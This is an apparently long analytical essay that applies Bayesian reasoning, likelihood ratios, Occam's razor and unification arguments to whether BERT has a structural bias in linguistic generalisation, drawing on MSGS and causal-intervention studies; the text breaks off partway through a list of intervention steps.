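Even if both assumptions hold and Warstadt and Bowman's 5% is correct, that figure is not enough to calculate what most readers want to know, which is how probable it is that BERT has a structural bias. The calculation needs two more numbers, and the paper gives neither. Of the calculations about BERT below, only the 5% comes from the paper.

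| Quantity | Question | Value for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Tail probability | If BERT follows surface rules, how probable are three or more matches? | 5.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable are exactly three matches with a structural bias than without one? | About 6 |
| Posterior probability | How probable is a structural bias, given the three matches? | 86% for someone who began at 50%, 41% for someone who began at 10% |

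### The smoke alarm

Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm goes off on 5% of evenings without a fire and always goes off when there is one. Fires break out on one evening in a thousand. Over 1,000 evenings, the alarm sounds about 51 times, once with a fire and 50 times without one. If it sounds tonight, the probability that there is no fire is 50/51, or about 98%, even though the alarm sounds on only 5% of evenings without a fire.

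Someone who reads the BERT figure as "a 5% chance that it was chance" confuses the same two probabilities. Statisticians call this kind of tail probability a *p-value*, and the mistake is so common that the American Statistical Association warned against it in a formal statement in 2016. *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, describes a p-value as "a statement about data in relation to a specified hypothetical explanation", not about whether the explanation is true. By itself, a p-value near 0.05 is only weak evidence against the chance hypothesis.

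The exact figure for BERT is 0.0508, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The statement rejects such thresholds as a test of truth, and a difference of 0.0008 is no reason to change one's mind about BERT.

### How well each hypothesis predicts three matches

A likelihood ratio compares the probability of the same result under two hypotheses. The result here is exactly three matches, not "at least three", which would also cover a fourth match that did not happen.

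Under the chance hypothesis, exactly three matches have a probability of 12/256, or 4.7%. The bias hypothesis gives no probability until someone decides how often the bias should show. If it shows in 90% of domains, independently,

P(exactly three, given the bias) = 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.2916

likelihood ratio = 0.2916 ÷ 0.0469 ≈ 6.2

Taking the domains one at a time gives the same ratio. A match is 0.9 ÷ 0.25, or 3.6, times as probable with the bias as without it. A miss is 0.75 ÷ 0.1, or 7.5, times as probable without the bias as with it. Three matches and a miss therefore give 3.6³ ÷ 7.5, or 6.2. A miss changes the ratio more than a match does. If BERT had matched in all four domains, the ratio would have been about 168.

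Using "at least three" for both hypotheses would give 94.8% ÷ 5.1%, or nearly 19. That is three times too high, because more than two-thirds of the 94.8% is the probability of a perfect score, which BERT did not get.

### From the ratio to a probability

Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a probability:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Two people can accept every number in the BERT calculation and still disagree about whether BERT has a structural bias, if they started with different odds. Someone who gave a structural bias a 50% chance began with odds of 1 to 1 and now has odds of 6.2 to 1, a probability of 86%. Someone who gave it a 10% chance began with odds of 1 to 9 and now has odds of 6.2 to 9, a probability of 41%.

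Both sets of odds depend on the chance hypothesis. The table repeats the calculation for some of the chance rates and the correlation considered earlier, keeping the bias at 90% with independent domains.

| Chance hypothesis | Exactly three matches | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 1/8 | 0.7% | 43 | 98% | 83% |
| Rate of 1/4 | 4.7% | 6.2 | 86% | 41% |
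| Rate of 1/4, correlation of 0.2 | 8.6% | 3.4 | 77% | 27% |
| Rate of 1/2 | 25% | 1.2 | 54% | 11% |

With a chance rate of 1/2, the experiment should leave everyone almost exactly where they started.

People do weigh evidence against prior plausibility in roughly this way. Griffiths (2004), in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, gave 101 Stanford students the results of eight experiments with 100 trials each. Some students read that people claiming psychic powers had tried to influence a coin, and others that drugs were meant to influence the sex of baby rats. The numbers were the same in both stories. The students needed much stronger results before they believed in the psychics, and treated 87 heads about as they treated 63 male rats. By the formula that Griffiths uses, 63 out of 100 favours a real effect by a ratio of about 4, and 87 out of 100 by more than a trillion. (These two ratios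 are not in the thesis.)

A structural bias in BERT was more plausible from the start than psychokinesis. Warstadt and Bowman could point out that BERT came close to human performance when fine-tuned to judge the acceptability of example sentences from linguistics publications, and that other researchers had recovered grammatical trees from its internal representations. But the sequential networks in the earlier studies had not shown a consistent bias towards structural rules, and a network can represent structure without being biased towards using it. I don't think a prior probability of either 10% or 50% would have been unreasonable in 2020.

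### The failed domain

If BERT's bias applied without exception, the probability of exactly three matches would be zero. The polarity result refutes that hypothesis, no matter how improbable three accidental matches are. Anyone who still believes in a bias has to allow for exceptions, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many they allow.

| Share of domains in which the bias shows | Probability of exactly three matches | Ratio to chance | Ratio if all four had matched |
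|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 256 |
| 99% | 3.9% | 0.8 | 246 |
| 95% | 17.1% | 3.7 | 209 |
| 90% | 29.2% | 6.2 | 168 |
| 75% | 42.2% | 9.0 | 81 |
| 50% | 25.0% | 5.3 | 16 |

BERT's result is slightly less probable under a bias that shows in 99% of domains than under chance. It is improbable under both, so a small tail probability under chance is not enough to support a rival hypothesis, which must also make the result more probable than chance does.

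The highest ratio any fixed rate can give is 9, and only at a rate of 75%. Choosing 75% because BERT matched in three domains out of four, and then claiming the 9, would be cheating. The 90% in the main calculation is also an assumption, but it is close to what most people would mean by a bias that generally holds but sometimes fails.

BERT's polarity result may reflect a structural rule that English lacks. Counting it as a match for that reason would raise the ratio from 6 to 168 without any new data. But the broader definition of a match would then have to apply in all four domains and to both hypotheses.

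### Structural in some domains, surface in others

So far BERT has had either a structural bias or nothing but surface rules. It could also follow the structural rule for some phenomena and a surface rule for others. Suppose each domain has an even chance of going either way. Where BERT follows the structural rule, it always matches, and where it follows a surface rule, it matches a quarter of the time. The probability of a match in any one domain is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, and

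P(exactly three, given the mixture) = 4 × (5/8)³ × (3/8) ≈ 36.6%

This mixed hypothesis predicts BERT's result better than the 90% bias does. If all three hypotheses began with equal probability, the result would leave pure chance at 7%, the bias at 41% and the mixture at 52%. The 86% in the earlier calculation was so high partly because that calculation left out the mixture. BERT's three matches are mainly evidence against surface rules in all four domains. They hardly distinguish a general bias from a patchy one.

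On the mixed hypothesis, four of every five matches come from the structural rule and one comes from a surface rule that happens to give the same answers. The probability that all three of BERT's matches came from the structural rule is therefore (4/5)³, or 51%. Someone who rejects chance as the explanation for all three matches can still reasonably suspect that BERT passed one of the tests by accident.

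The bias and the mixture differ only in degree. A mixture with structural rules in about 87% of domains and accidental matches in a quarter of the rest would produce the same 90% rate as the bias. The bias and the even mixture, however, predict different results for new domains. In ten more independent domains, a 90% bias would have a 74% chance of producing at least nine matches, compared with 6% for the even mixture.

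One could avoid committing to any mixture and say only that BERT matches at some unknown rate. Griffiths uses this kind of hypothesis for the coin tosses. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, every number of heads from 0 to *N* is equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/(*N* + 1). For four domains that is 1/5, which is 4.3 times the probability under chance. The hypothesis's vagueness lowers this ratio, because it gives the same 20% probability to no matches.

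### Coincidences noticed afterwards

Much of the research on coincidences concerns events that nobody predicted. On 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on New York, the state's three-digit lottery drew 9-1-1. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, put the probability at 1 in 1,000. The draw 7-2-3 was equally probable, but nobody would have noticed it. They argue that a coincidence, besides being improbable, supports some alternative to what we currently believe, though not necessarily by enough to overcome that alternative's low prior probability. If somebody had arranged the draw to mark the anniversary, 9-1-1 would have been far more probable than 7-2-3, but hardly anyone thinks the draw was arranged.

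BERT's result supports a structural bias by a factor of 6, but someone who initially gave the bias a 10% chance would still find it slightly less likely than not. Griffiths's thesis calls such results "suspicious coincidences", which need further investigation.

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller took a more sceptical view in 1989. As Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001) explain in *Randomness and Coincidences*, they traced the surprising frequency of coincidences to our flexibility about what counts as one. People accept near misses and many different kinds of connection, and everyday life offers a vast number of opportunities. Diaconis and Mosteller called the effect of those opportunities the law of truly large numbers. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* gives the example of events with a probability of one in a million, of which the United States alone should expect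 nearly 100,000 a year. (A population of 250 million with one opportunity each per day would have 91,250.)

If 20 research groups each tested a different learner that used only surface rules, in four independent domains with a chance rate of 1/4, each group would have a 5% probability of finding three or more matches. The probability that at least one group would do so is 65%. A reader who heard only about that group's result would see a 5% coincidence.

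Flexibility matters even when there is only one experiment. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) illustrates this with the British lottery, which for years drew six numbers from 49, giving any particular set a probability of about 1 in 14 million. If someone wrote down six numbers beforehand and later learned that they had come up at some point, that would be evidence of many draws. Looking up a winning set provides no such evidence, however improbable the set, because it was chosen after it had won.

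The same issue arose in a dispute over a tomb in Jerusalem. The statistician Andrey Feuerverger had analysed how surprising it was that its burial boxes bore a particular cluster of New Testament names. Höfling and Wasserman (2008), in *Discussion of: Statistical Analysis of an Archeological Find*, objected that the hypothesis came after the data. They asked instead how likely it was to find some interesting set of names after looking at several tombs. In *Rejoinder of: Statistical Analysis of an Archeological Find* (2008), Feuerverger replied that they had misdescribed the calculation. He agreed, however, that coincidence should be considered as an explanation, since odds of 1,000 to 1 are "hardly uncommon" among coincidences.

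### What a prediction in advance changes

Warstadt and Bowman fixed which labelling would count as structural in each domain before BERT labelled anything, so they could not search the answers for a pattern and then call it structural. But the paper does not state in advance how many domains had to match, how consistent the restarts had to be, or where the bias might fail.

The last of these matters most, because they conclude that BERT probably has a structural bias "at least outside of the NPI domain" (NPIs are negative polarity items). Suppose they had predicted exactly that, with the bias showing in 90% of the other domains and BERT following surface rules for polarity items. The polarity result is then equally probable with or without the bias, so the ratio depends only on the three matches and is 3.6³, or about 47.

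Now suppose they had predicted only that one of the four domains would be an exception, with each equally likely. A failure in polarity items is much less probable under this hypothesis, because the exception would more likely be in one of the other three domains. The ratio falls to 13. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from naming the exception.

Bayes' rule does not take into account when someone wrote down a hypothesis. But when someone names an exception only after the failure, a reader cannot tell how many other exceptions would have seemed equally reasonable. For this reason, the American Statistical Association, in its statement, asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and how they chose what to report. A prediction made in advance gives readers this information.

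A hypothesis formed after the fact can still gain support from new evidence. Griffiths recounts how Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths about 76 years apart. Halley concluded that they were one comet and predicted that it would return in about 1758, and it appeared in December of that year.

A fifth domain could serve the same purpose for BERT, provided someone stated beforehand which answers would count as a match. If a person is choosing only between the 90% bias and chance at 1/4, and thinks a bias is 86% likely after the first four domains, a match would raise that probability to 96%. A miss would lower it to 45%, which is below that person's estimate before the first test.

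## Occam's razor and the weight of convergent evidence

Warstadt and Bowman use Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable, to argue that BERT has a structural bias. That bias alone would explain BERT's answers on questions, reflexives and tense. Without it, BERT must have learned a surface rule in each domain, and all three rules must happen to give the structural answers, which is improbable.

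The likelihood ratio of about 6 for BERT's results already reflects how improbable those three accidents are, so giving the bias extra credit for avoiding them counts the same improbability twice. The razor matters only if it adds something to the ratio or shows which hypothesis the ratio supports. Of the probabilities and ratios for BERT below, only the 1/4 comes from the papers.

### Simplicity as a prior and simplicity as a likelihood

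The medieval philosopher William of Ockham wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Several different principles now go by his name, as the philosopher Elliott Sober (2026) explains in *Ockham's Razor*. In an earlier essay, *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, Sober uses Bayes' theorem to work out how any of them could make a hypothesis more plausible. Given evidence E, hypothesis H₁ is more probable than H₂ exactly when

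P(E given H₁) × P(H₁) > P(E given H₂) × P(H₂)

Bayes' theorem has no separate term for simplicity. A simpler hypothesis can therefore gain an advantage only from a higher prior probability, P(H), or a higher likelihood, P(E given H), which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Sober illustrates the prior reading with an example from biology. When wolves attack, musk oxen form a circle with the adult males on the outside. Some biologists thought this behaviour evolved for the good of the herd. George Williams proposed in 1966 that each animal simply does what is best for itself: large animals do better to stand their ground, and smaller ones to flee to the middle. Williams called this explanation more parsimonious. Both explanations predict the circle, so Sober argues that only their priors can separate them. Williams's explanation is more plausible because population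 geneticists already had reason to think that traits which help the group and harm the individual rarely evolve, not because of its simplicity as such.

A general rule that simpler theories have higher priors is much harder to defend. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, says that this idea "at best" plays "third fiddle" to other justifications of parsimony. The rule is uncontroversial in one case. If one theory consists of claim A and another of claims A and B, the first is at least as probable as the second. For BERT, this favours caution. The claim that BERT follows structural rules in these three domains is at least as probable as the claim that it follows them in these three and in most others, and a general structural bias requires something like the second claim.

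It is also unclear which hypothesis about BERT is simpler. The structural hypothesis needs only one bias where the alternative needs three surface rules, but a rule about main clauses requires a network to keep track of clauses, while "the last auxiliary" requires it to remember only one word. Sober describes the same problem in the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others see. Chimpanzees competing with a human for food reach for it in ways that the human cannot see or hear, and both sides appeal to Occam's razor to explain this. Those who credit chimpanzees with mind-reading say that it explains many experiments at once, whereas their opponents need a different explanation for each. The opponents reply that everyone already agrees chimpanzees respond to behaviour, so nothing more is needed.

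The likelihood reading fits Warstadt and Bowman's argument better, because they argue that the agreement would be improbable without a common cause. If a structural bias shows in 90% of domains, the probability of three matches in three domains is 0.9³, or 73%, compared with 1/64, or 1.6%, for separate surface rules. But if the bias showed in only 20% of domains, the probability would be 0.8%, lower than for separate surface rules. Sober argues more generally that a common cause has the higher likelihood under some assumptions and the lower likelihood under others, and that which assumptions hold is an empirical matter. On this reading the razor adds nothing to the likelihood ratio, and any doubt about the chance rate or the independence of the domains applies to it too.

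### Myrvold's measure of unification

Agreement between results can still be evidence in itself. *On The Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) gives a simple example. Someone shows you two records of ten coin tosses, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. The records may describe the same ten tosses of one fair coin, or they may describe separate tosses of two fair coins. Each record alone has a probability of 1/1,024 on both hypotheses, so neither favours one hypothesis over the other. Together, the records have a probability of 1/1,024 if they describe the same tosses and 1/1,024² if they describe separate ones. The pair therefore favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 1,024, and all of that support comes from the relation between the records.

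Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), had already given a formula for this kind of support. It needs a measure of how informative two results are about each other:

I(e₁, e₂) = log₂ [P(e₁ and e₂) ÷ (P(e₁) × P(e₂))]

This is zero if the results are independent and positive if each makes the other more probable. Define the support that evidence *e* gives a hypothesis *h* as log₂ [P(h given e) ÷ P(h)]. It then follows from Bayes' theorem that

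support from e₁ and e₂ = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + U

U = I(e₁, e₂ given h) − I(e₁, e₂)

The extra term U is the amount by which *h* makes the two results more informative about each other. It can be negative. The same formula works for more than two results. If we measure support by the change in the odds of *h*, the extra term becomes the information the results give about each other if *h* is true, minus the information they give about each other if *h* is false.

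Myrvold's main application is to astronomy. Mars takes 1.88 years to travel around the sky, and about every 2.14 years it appears to move backwards for a while. In the basic version of Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, separate circles produce these two motions, so an astronomer can't infer anything about one number from the other. In Copernicus's system, Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, and the Earth gains a full lap every 1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.88) years, which is 2.14. The two numbers favour Copernicus only when taken together. A believer in Ptolemy could add a clause saying that the two motions happen to keep in step. The data would then support the strengthened theory as much as the Copernican one, but the strengthened theory would start from a lower prior, because nothing in Ptolemy's system gives a reason to expect the clause to be true.

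### One unknown bias

The same reasoning applies to BERT if a single, unspecified disposition governs its answers in every domain. Suppose there are four equally likely dispositions, one for each way of labelling a test pair, and only one gives the structural answers. The probability of a match in one domain is then 1/4, as it is with separate surface rules. But if BERT matches in one domain, it is certain to match in the rest.

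| Domains, all matching | Separate surface rules | One unknown bias | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1/4 | 64 |

In general, the ratio for *n* domains is

(1/4) ÷ (1/4)ⁿ = 4ⁿ⁻¹

Each match has probability 1/4 whether or not there is a single bias, so no match supports the single bias on its own. All the support comes from Myrvold's extra term, which grows by two bits (a factor of four) with each domain after the first. This is the best case for the idea that matches can give more support together than the sum of what they give separately.

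BERT's actual results are less helpful, because it failed to match for polarity items. To allow for that miss, suppose that the disposition shows in 90% of domains, and that in the other 10% BERT gives one of the three remaining labellings at random. The chance of a match in any one domain is still 1/4:

1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × (0.1 ÷ 3) = 1/4

The probability of exactly three matches in four domains is now 7.3%, compared with 4.7% for separate rules, a ratio of only 1.6. Four matches would have given a ratio of 42. BERT's record therefore gives little support for a unified explanation over separate rules.

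### Which hypothesis the agreement supports

The hypothesis that BERT has a structural bias does not get the extra term when the only alternative is separate surface rules. The hypothesis specifies the disposition, so if it is true, BERT has a 90% chance of matching the structural rule in each domain, whatever happened in the others. The results are then independent of each other, and the total support for the bias is the sum of the support from each domain.

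The specific hypothesis gets a ratio of 6.2, about four times the vague one's 1.6, but its prior is four times smaller because a structural bias was only one of four equally likely versions of "some single bias". The two calculations therefore end at practically the same probability. The first includes the improbability of guessing the right version in the prior, while the second includes it in the ratio. Combining the larger ratio with the larger prior would leave that improbability out and give too high a result.

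Myrvold illustrates the point with a patient who has two symptoms. One disease might cause both, or the patient might have two diseases that cause one symptom each. If each symptom is equally likely under either explanation, the symptoms support both explanations equally, and the choice depends on whether the single disease is more or less common than the combination of the other two. Preferring a shared cause would be a mistake if many more patients catch both of the other diseases than catch the single one.

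BERT might similarly have one general structural bias, or three separate structural habits learned for questions, reflexives and tense. Three matches cannot distinguish these possibilities. If the general bias had a prior probability of 10% and each habit an independent prior of 30%, the three habits together would have a probability of 2.7%, so the general bias would be more likely. If each habit had a prior of 60%, the three together would have a probability of 21.6% and would be more likely than the general bias. Nobody knows which priors are closer to the truth, though pretraining on billions of words gave BERT many opportunities to learn habits separately.

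So agreement supports the claim that the results have a common cause more directly than it supports any claim about what that cause is. Sober makes this distinction about child development. At around 18 months, children start sorting objects into categories without being asked and wanting a name for everything. The shared timing is evidence that one change produced both behaviors. Some psychologists also claim that this change is a new way of representing the world. That claim needs separate evidence, and they have some. Changes occur together within one area of thinking but not across areas, which counts against a general improvement in memory or attention.

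### Surprise as evidence

Some philosophers think Myrvold's formula leaves out part of what makes a unifying explanation convincing, and *Unification and Surprise* (Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, 2025) reviews their objections. Marc Lange objected that a theory made by joining two unrelated theories could get a boost from the formula's extra term, although it explains nothing. Thomas Blanchard pointed out that the hypothesis that measurements will go on agreeing by pure chance gets the same boost as a real explanation of why they agree, and proposed giving explanatory hypotheses higher priors. Myrvold accepts that the boosts are equal, but holds that hypotheses that assume a coincidence usually lose because they were improbable to begin with.

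Castellani and colleagues' own proposal is that the existence of a unifying theory can be evidence. Often nobody expects that one theory could cover two very different sets of data. If somebody then finds one that does, a good explanation of why the data allowed it is that the truth is unified. Let *p* be the prior probability that the true theory is unified, and *f* the probability that some unified theory would fit the data even if the true one is not. After the discovery,

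P(the true theory is unified) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

Their clearest example is from particle physics. Grand unified theories treat the strong and electroweak forces as parts of a single force, and they require the known particles to fall into particular groupings. By one estimate, only about 3% of the sets of particles physicists could have found would fit these groupings. If a physicist gave grand unification a 3% chance beforehand, learning that the actual set fits would raise that to 49%.

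Conspiracy theories fail the same test. They also unify many observations, which surprises their believers, but anyone free to invent secret plotters can unify almost any set of observations. Because *f* is close to 1, finding a unified story barely changes the probability.

This reply is of limited help to Warstadt and Bowman, because they had the structural hypothesis before they tested BERT rather than arriving at a unified theory after collecting puzzling results. The surprise was that BERT's answers fitted the hypothesis so often. The probability of that fit without a bias is the chance of accidental alignment, which the likelihood ratio already contains. Castellani and colleagues' *f* is more useful as a warning. Someone with a 10% prior who thinks a unified account would turn up falsely one time in ten ends with a posterior of 53%. If the definition of "structural" is loose enough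 to raise that chance to nine in ten, the posterior is 11%. Redescribing the polarity failure as a structural rule that English happens to lack loosens the definition and so raises *f*.

Castellani and colleagues also separate two inferences. The first goes from the surprise to "the true theory is unified", and the second from there to "the true theory is the one we found". The second is safe only if there are few other unified candidates, and discovering one unified theory sometimes reveals several more, as it did with grand unification. For BERT, there are at least two other candidates.

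### Does more varied evidence confirm more?

Scientists usually deal with rival candidates by varying the evidence. Most would rather have matches in three domains than three times as many test sentences about questions. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, state the general principle that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. The principle is intuitive but has exceptions.

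The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found some in 2003, using a model in which an unreliable source gives random answers. We can adapt the idea to BERT. Suppose a set of templates is either sound or unsound. With sound templates, BERT matches the structural rule exactly when it has a structural bias. With unsound ones, it matches at random a quarter of the time, bias or no bias. A tester gives each set only a 10% chance of being sound. If BERT matches once on each of two unrelated sets,

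likelihood ratio = [(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/4) ÷ (0.9 × 1/4)]² ≈ 2.1

If it matches on two tests from the same set,

likelihood ratio = (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/16) ÷ (0.9 × 1/16) ≈ 2.8

The less varied evidence is stronger here because unsound templates would seldom produce two matches in a row, so the second match also gives the tester a reason to trust the set. More varied evidence is stronger only when the tester starts with more confidence that the templates are sound. At a 50% chance of soundness, for example, two matches from unrelated sets give a ratio of 25, while two from a single set give 17.

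Claveau's objection to the assumption of random answers applies here because templates with a misleading cue produce the same result every time. If the model accounts for this, a second match from the same set adds no evidence.

| Source of two matches | Unsound templates give random results | Unsound templates repeat one result |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated sets | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| The same set | 2.8 | 1.4 |

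So variety is better when errors are systematic, but Claveau also found that this is not always true when sources can be partly independent. Suppose one person wrote two sets of templates, so that either both are sound or both are unsound, but their cues are unrelated if they are unsound. Two matches then give a ratio of 2.8 again, which is higher than two completely unrelated sets would give. Claveau and Grenier later showed that the principle that varied evidence is better can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable.

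These exceptions mean that the number of domains, and how different they look, are poor guides to how much the domains prove, though Warstadt and Bowman's choice to use several wasn't a bad one. Schupbach's emphasis on eliminating rival explanations gives a more practical test. A new domain is valuable if a rival that hasn't been ruled out predicts a different result there.

### Other single explanations

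A surface cue common to all the domains is a rival explanation. Like a structural bias, it would explain every match with one fact about BERT, so counting the coincidences each explanation requires cannot separate the two. Suppose that before any test a structural bias has a probability of 10%, a common cue 5%, and separate surface rules 85%, and that the bias and the cue always produce a match. Leaving the polarity result aside, the probabilities change as follows.

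| Matches, with no misses | Structural bias | Common cue | Separate surface rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 3 | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | Under 0.001% |

The probability of accidents soon becomes negligible, but the probability of the bias never exceeds two-thirds, however many domains the tester adds, because the cue predicts every match as well as the bias does. Myrvold's extra term is now negative for the bias. Each match taken separately would favour the bias over its alternatives by a factor of 3.4, which would give 40 for three matches. Together, the three matches favour it by a factor of only 14, because after one match a common cue would make the others unsurprising.

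No one has identified a surface cue that works in all three domains where BERT succeeded. The word after *who* could help with questions and tense, but reflexives have no such cue, because the word after *that* is the same in both sentences of a pair. The 5% is therefore only an illustration, and it may be too high.

Warstadt and Bowman included the tense task because of another possible explanation, that BERT passed the other tests by using knowledge of acceptability from pretraining. BERT would then need only to learn that class A means "acceptable". Under this explanation, BERT has knowledge of structure but does not prefer structural rules when it has to form a new rule.

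Knowing which sentences are acceptable cannot help in the tense domain, where every sentence is acceptable. English has no rule that sorts sentences by the tense of either an embedded verb or the first verb, and Warstadt and Bowman call the two hypotheses "equally arbitrary".

The table compares what each explanation predicts with what BERT did. "No prediction" means that a match would be an accident.

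| Explanation | Questions | Reflexives | Polarity items | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural bias | Match | Match | Match, or another structural rule | Match |
| Knowledge of acceptability | Match | Match | Match | No prediction |
| The word after *who* | Match | No prediction | No prediction | Match |
| BERT's result | Match | Match, less consistently | No match | Match |

Only the tense domain clearly separates a structural bias from knowledge of acceptability, so BERT's successes favour the bias over knowledge of acceptability as an explanation by a factor of 3.6, the ratio for a single match. The original argument's "three out of four" makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

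The polarity result may also count against the acceptability explanation. If BERT learned in pretraining where a negative word must appear, as Shin and colleagues' experiment suggests, classifiers using that knowledge should have matched the correct rule. A structural bias, by contrast, could have led them to a wrong structural rule.

Each rival in the table needs one accident to explain BERT's three successes, so the razor favours a structural bias over either rival alone. But both rivals could be true. Knowledge of acceptability would then explain questions and reflexives, and the word after *who* would explain tense, unless the full set of tense sentences rules that cue out. Together the rivals need no accidents, and they predict the three matches as well as a structural bias does. As with Myrvold's patient, the choice then depends on how common the combination is compared with a structural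 bias.

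## Experiments that separate a shared rule from a coincidence

Some experiments provide stronger evidence than another match would, because the competing explanations predict different results. A researcher can compare the structural rule with a surface rule chosen in advance, look inside the network for one mechanism that handles several constructions, or teach the rule in one language and test it in another.

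| Experiment | If the network uses a structural rule | If it uses a different surface rule in each domain | If it uses one surface cue everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit structure against a named surface rule, with new sentence patterns in the test | Answers follow structure | Answers follow the named rule or become inconsistent | Answers follow structure only if the cue still works in the new patterns |
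| Copy part of the network's internal state from one construction to another | Its prediction changes | No effect | Its prediction changes |
| Teach the rule in one language and test it in another | Scores rise | Scores stay the same | Scores rise if the cue exists in both languages |

Copying a model's internal states and switching languages can reveal when agreement across test domains comes from a series of unrelated coincidences. A model that relies on a single surface cue could pass both tests, so these experiments still need controls for particular cues.

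### Naming the surface rule in advance

In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues tested RoBERTa on MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), a set of sorting tasks that pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. The linguistic features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb ending in *-ing*, and the construction in "Sue is eager to sleep", as opposed to "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features are *the* as the first word, *the* anywhere in the sentence, *the* before *a*, a length above some limit, and title case.

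In each of the 20 tasks, the two features always go together in training and come apart in the test. The table gives sentences from the task that pairs the *-ing* verb with the word *the*. Its last column, which is not in the paper, adds a surface rule that the experiment was not designed to test. (It ignores auxiliaries such as *were*.)

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in *-ing* | Contains *the* | First verb in *-ing* |
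|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, class A | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training, class B | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase | No | No | No |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children | Yes | No | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children | No | Yes | Yes |
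| Extra check | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extra check | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children | No | No | Yes |

A network that learned either "contains *the*" or "the first verb ends in *-ing*" gets both test sentences wrong. The second rule fails only because the test sentences, unlike the training sentences, have another verb before the main one. The extra sentences separate the two surface rules, because "contains *the*" labels them correctly and the first-verb rule does not.

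Warstadt and colleagues scored each network from −1 to 1. A network scored 1 if it always gave the labels of the linguistic rule, −1 if it always gave the opposite labels, and 0 if it favoured neither. If errors are equally common in both classes, 75% correct gives a score of 0.5.

Warstadt and colleagues also ran nine *control tasks*, one for each feature, to check that the networks could detect that feature when nothing competed with it. Most networks did almost perfectly, even with new sentence patterns, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and on the "eager" construction. Results from networks that scored below 0.7 on a relevant control were left out, so the remaining networks were able to use the linguistic rule even when they followed a surface rule instead.

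To measure how strongly a network was biased toward a surface rule, researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences (10, 30 or 100 in a set of 10,000) with ones that followed only the linguistic rule. Networks pretrained on a billion words began to favour the linguistic rule between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on one million words never fully switched. Only the network pretrained on about 30 billion words had a fairly regular linguistic bias from the start, and even it used the surface rule much of the time when the training set contained none of the replacement sentences.

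This measure is finer than Warstadt and Bowman's count of matches, since two networks that both fail the original test can differ in how much evidence it takes to change them. However, the added sentences follow the training patterns, so they are evidence against "contains *the*" but not "first verb". The evidence against "first verb" comes only from the new patterns in the test.

The number of networks that appeared to have a linguistic bias also depended heavily on which surface rule was tested against the linguistic one. Most networks preferred the linguistic rule to one based on sentence length, even without added sentences. Hardly any preferred it to one based on capitalisation, and most strongly preferred capitalisation. *More Room for Language* (2024), a study of networks that can look up text, also found that preferences varied by feature. It reports 20 runs for each pair of features,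 and length was the hardest surface feature for the networks to detect.

Researchers have since used MSGS in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train networks on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that scores were mostly negative, so networks trained on this much text tend to prefer surface features. Two entries, ELC-BERT and Contextualizer, did much better, and ELC-BERT sometimes beat Llama 2, a far larger network. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reproduces the official results, in which ELC-BERT has an MSGS score of 47.2 with 100 million words and 29.4 with 10 million, while another leading entry in the 100-million-word version has 0.2. A network's design can therefore partly make up for having less training text.

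MSGS addresses the objection that a particular surface rule went unchecked, but only for the five rules it includes and any others that happen to fail on its new patterns. Its four linguistic features are also narrow examples of broad categories. The *-ing* task is the closest to the structural rules in the BERT experiment, but a high score on it would not show whether the network used the same knowledge for questions or reflexives.

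### Looking for one mechanism inside the network

A network can score equally well on two constructions while processing them quite differently. To find out whether it processes them in the same way, researchers can alter its internal state partway through a sentence and see how its prediction of the next word changes.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used this method on sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", *who* is the object of *liked* but comes before *the man*. Linguists call *who* the *filler* and the empty place after *liked* the *gap*. This sentence is complete, but "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it still needs an object such as *him*. Similarly, the *cleft* "It was the boy that the man liked" is complete, but "It was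 clear that the man liked" is not.

At each layer, a network represents each word as a long list of numbers. The intervention has four steps.

1. Run the network on "I know who the man liked" and record its list for one word at one layer. Call this list *s*, for source.
2. Run it on "I know that the man liked" and record the list at the same place. Call this one *b*, for base.
3. Change *b* so that it matches *s* in one respect and is otherwise the same.
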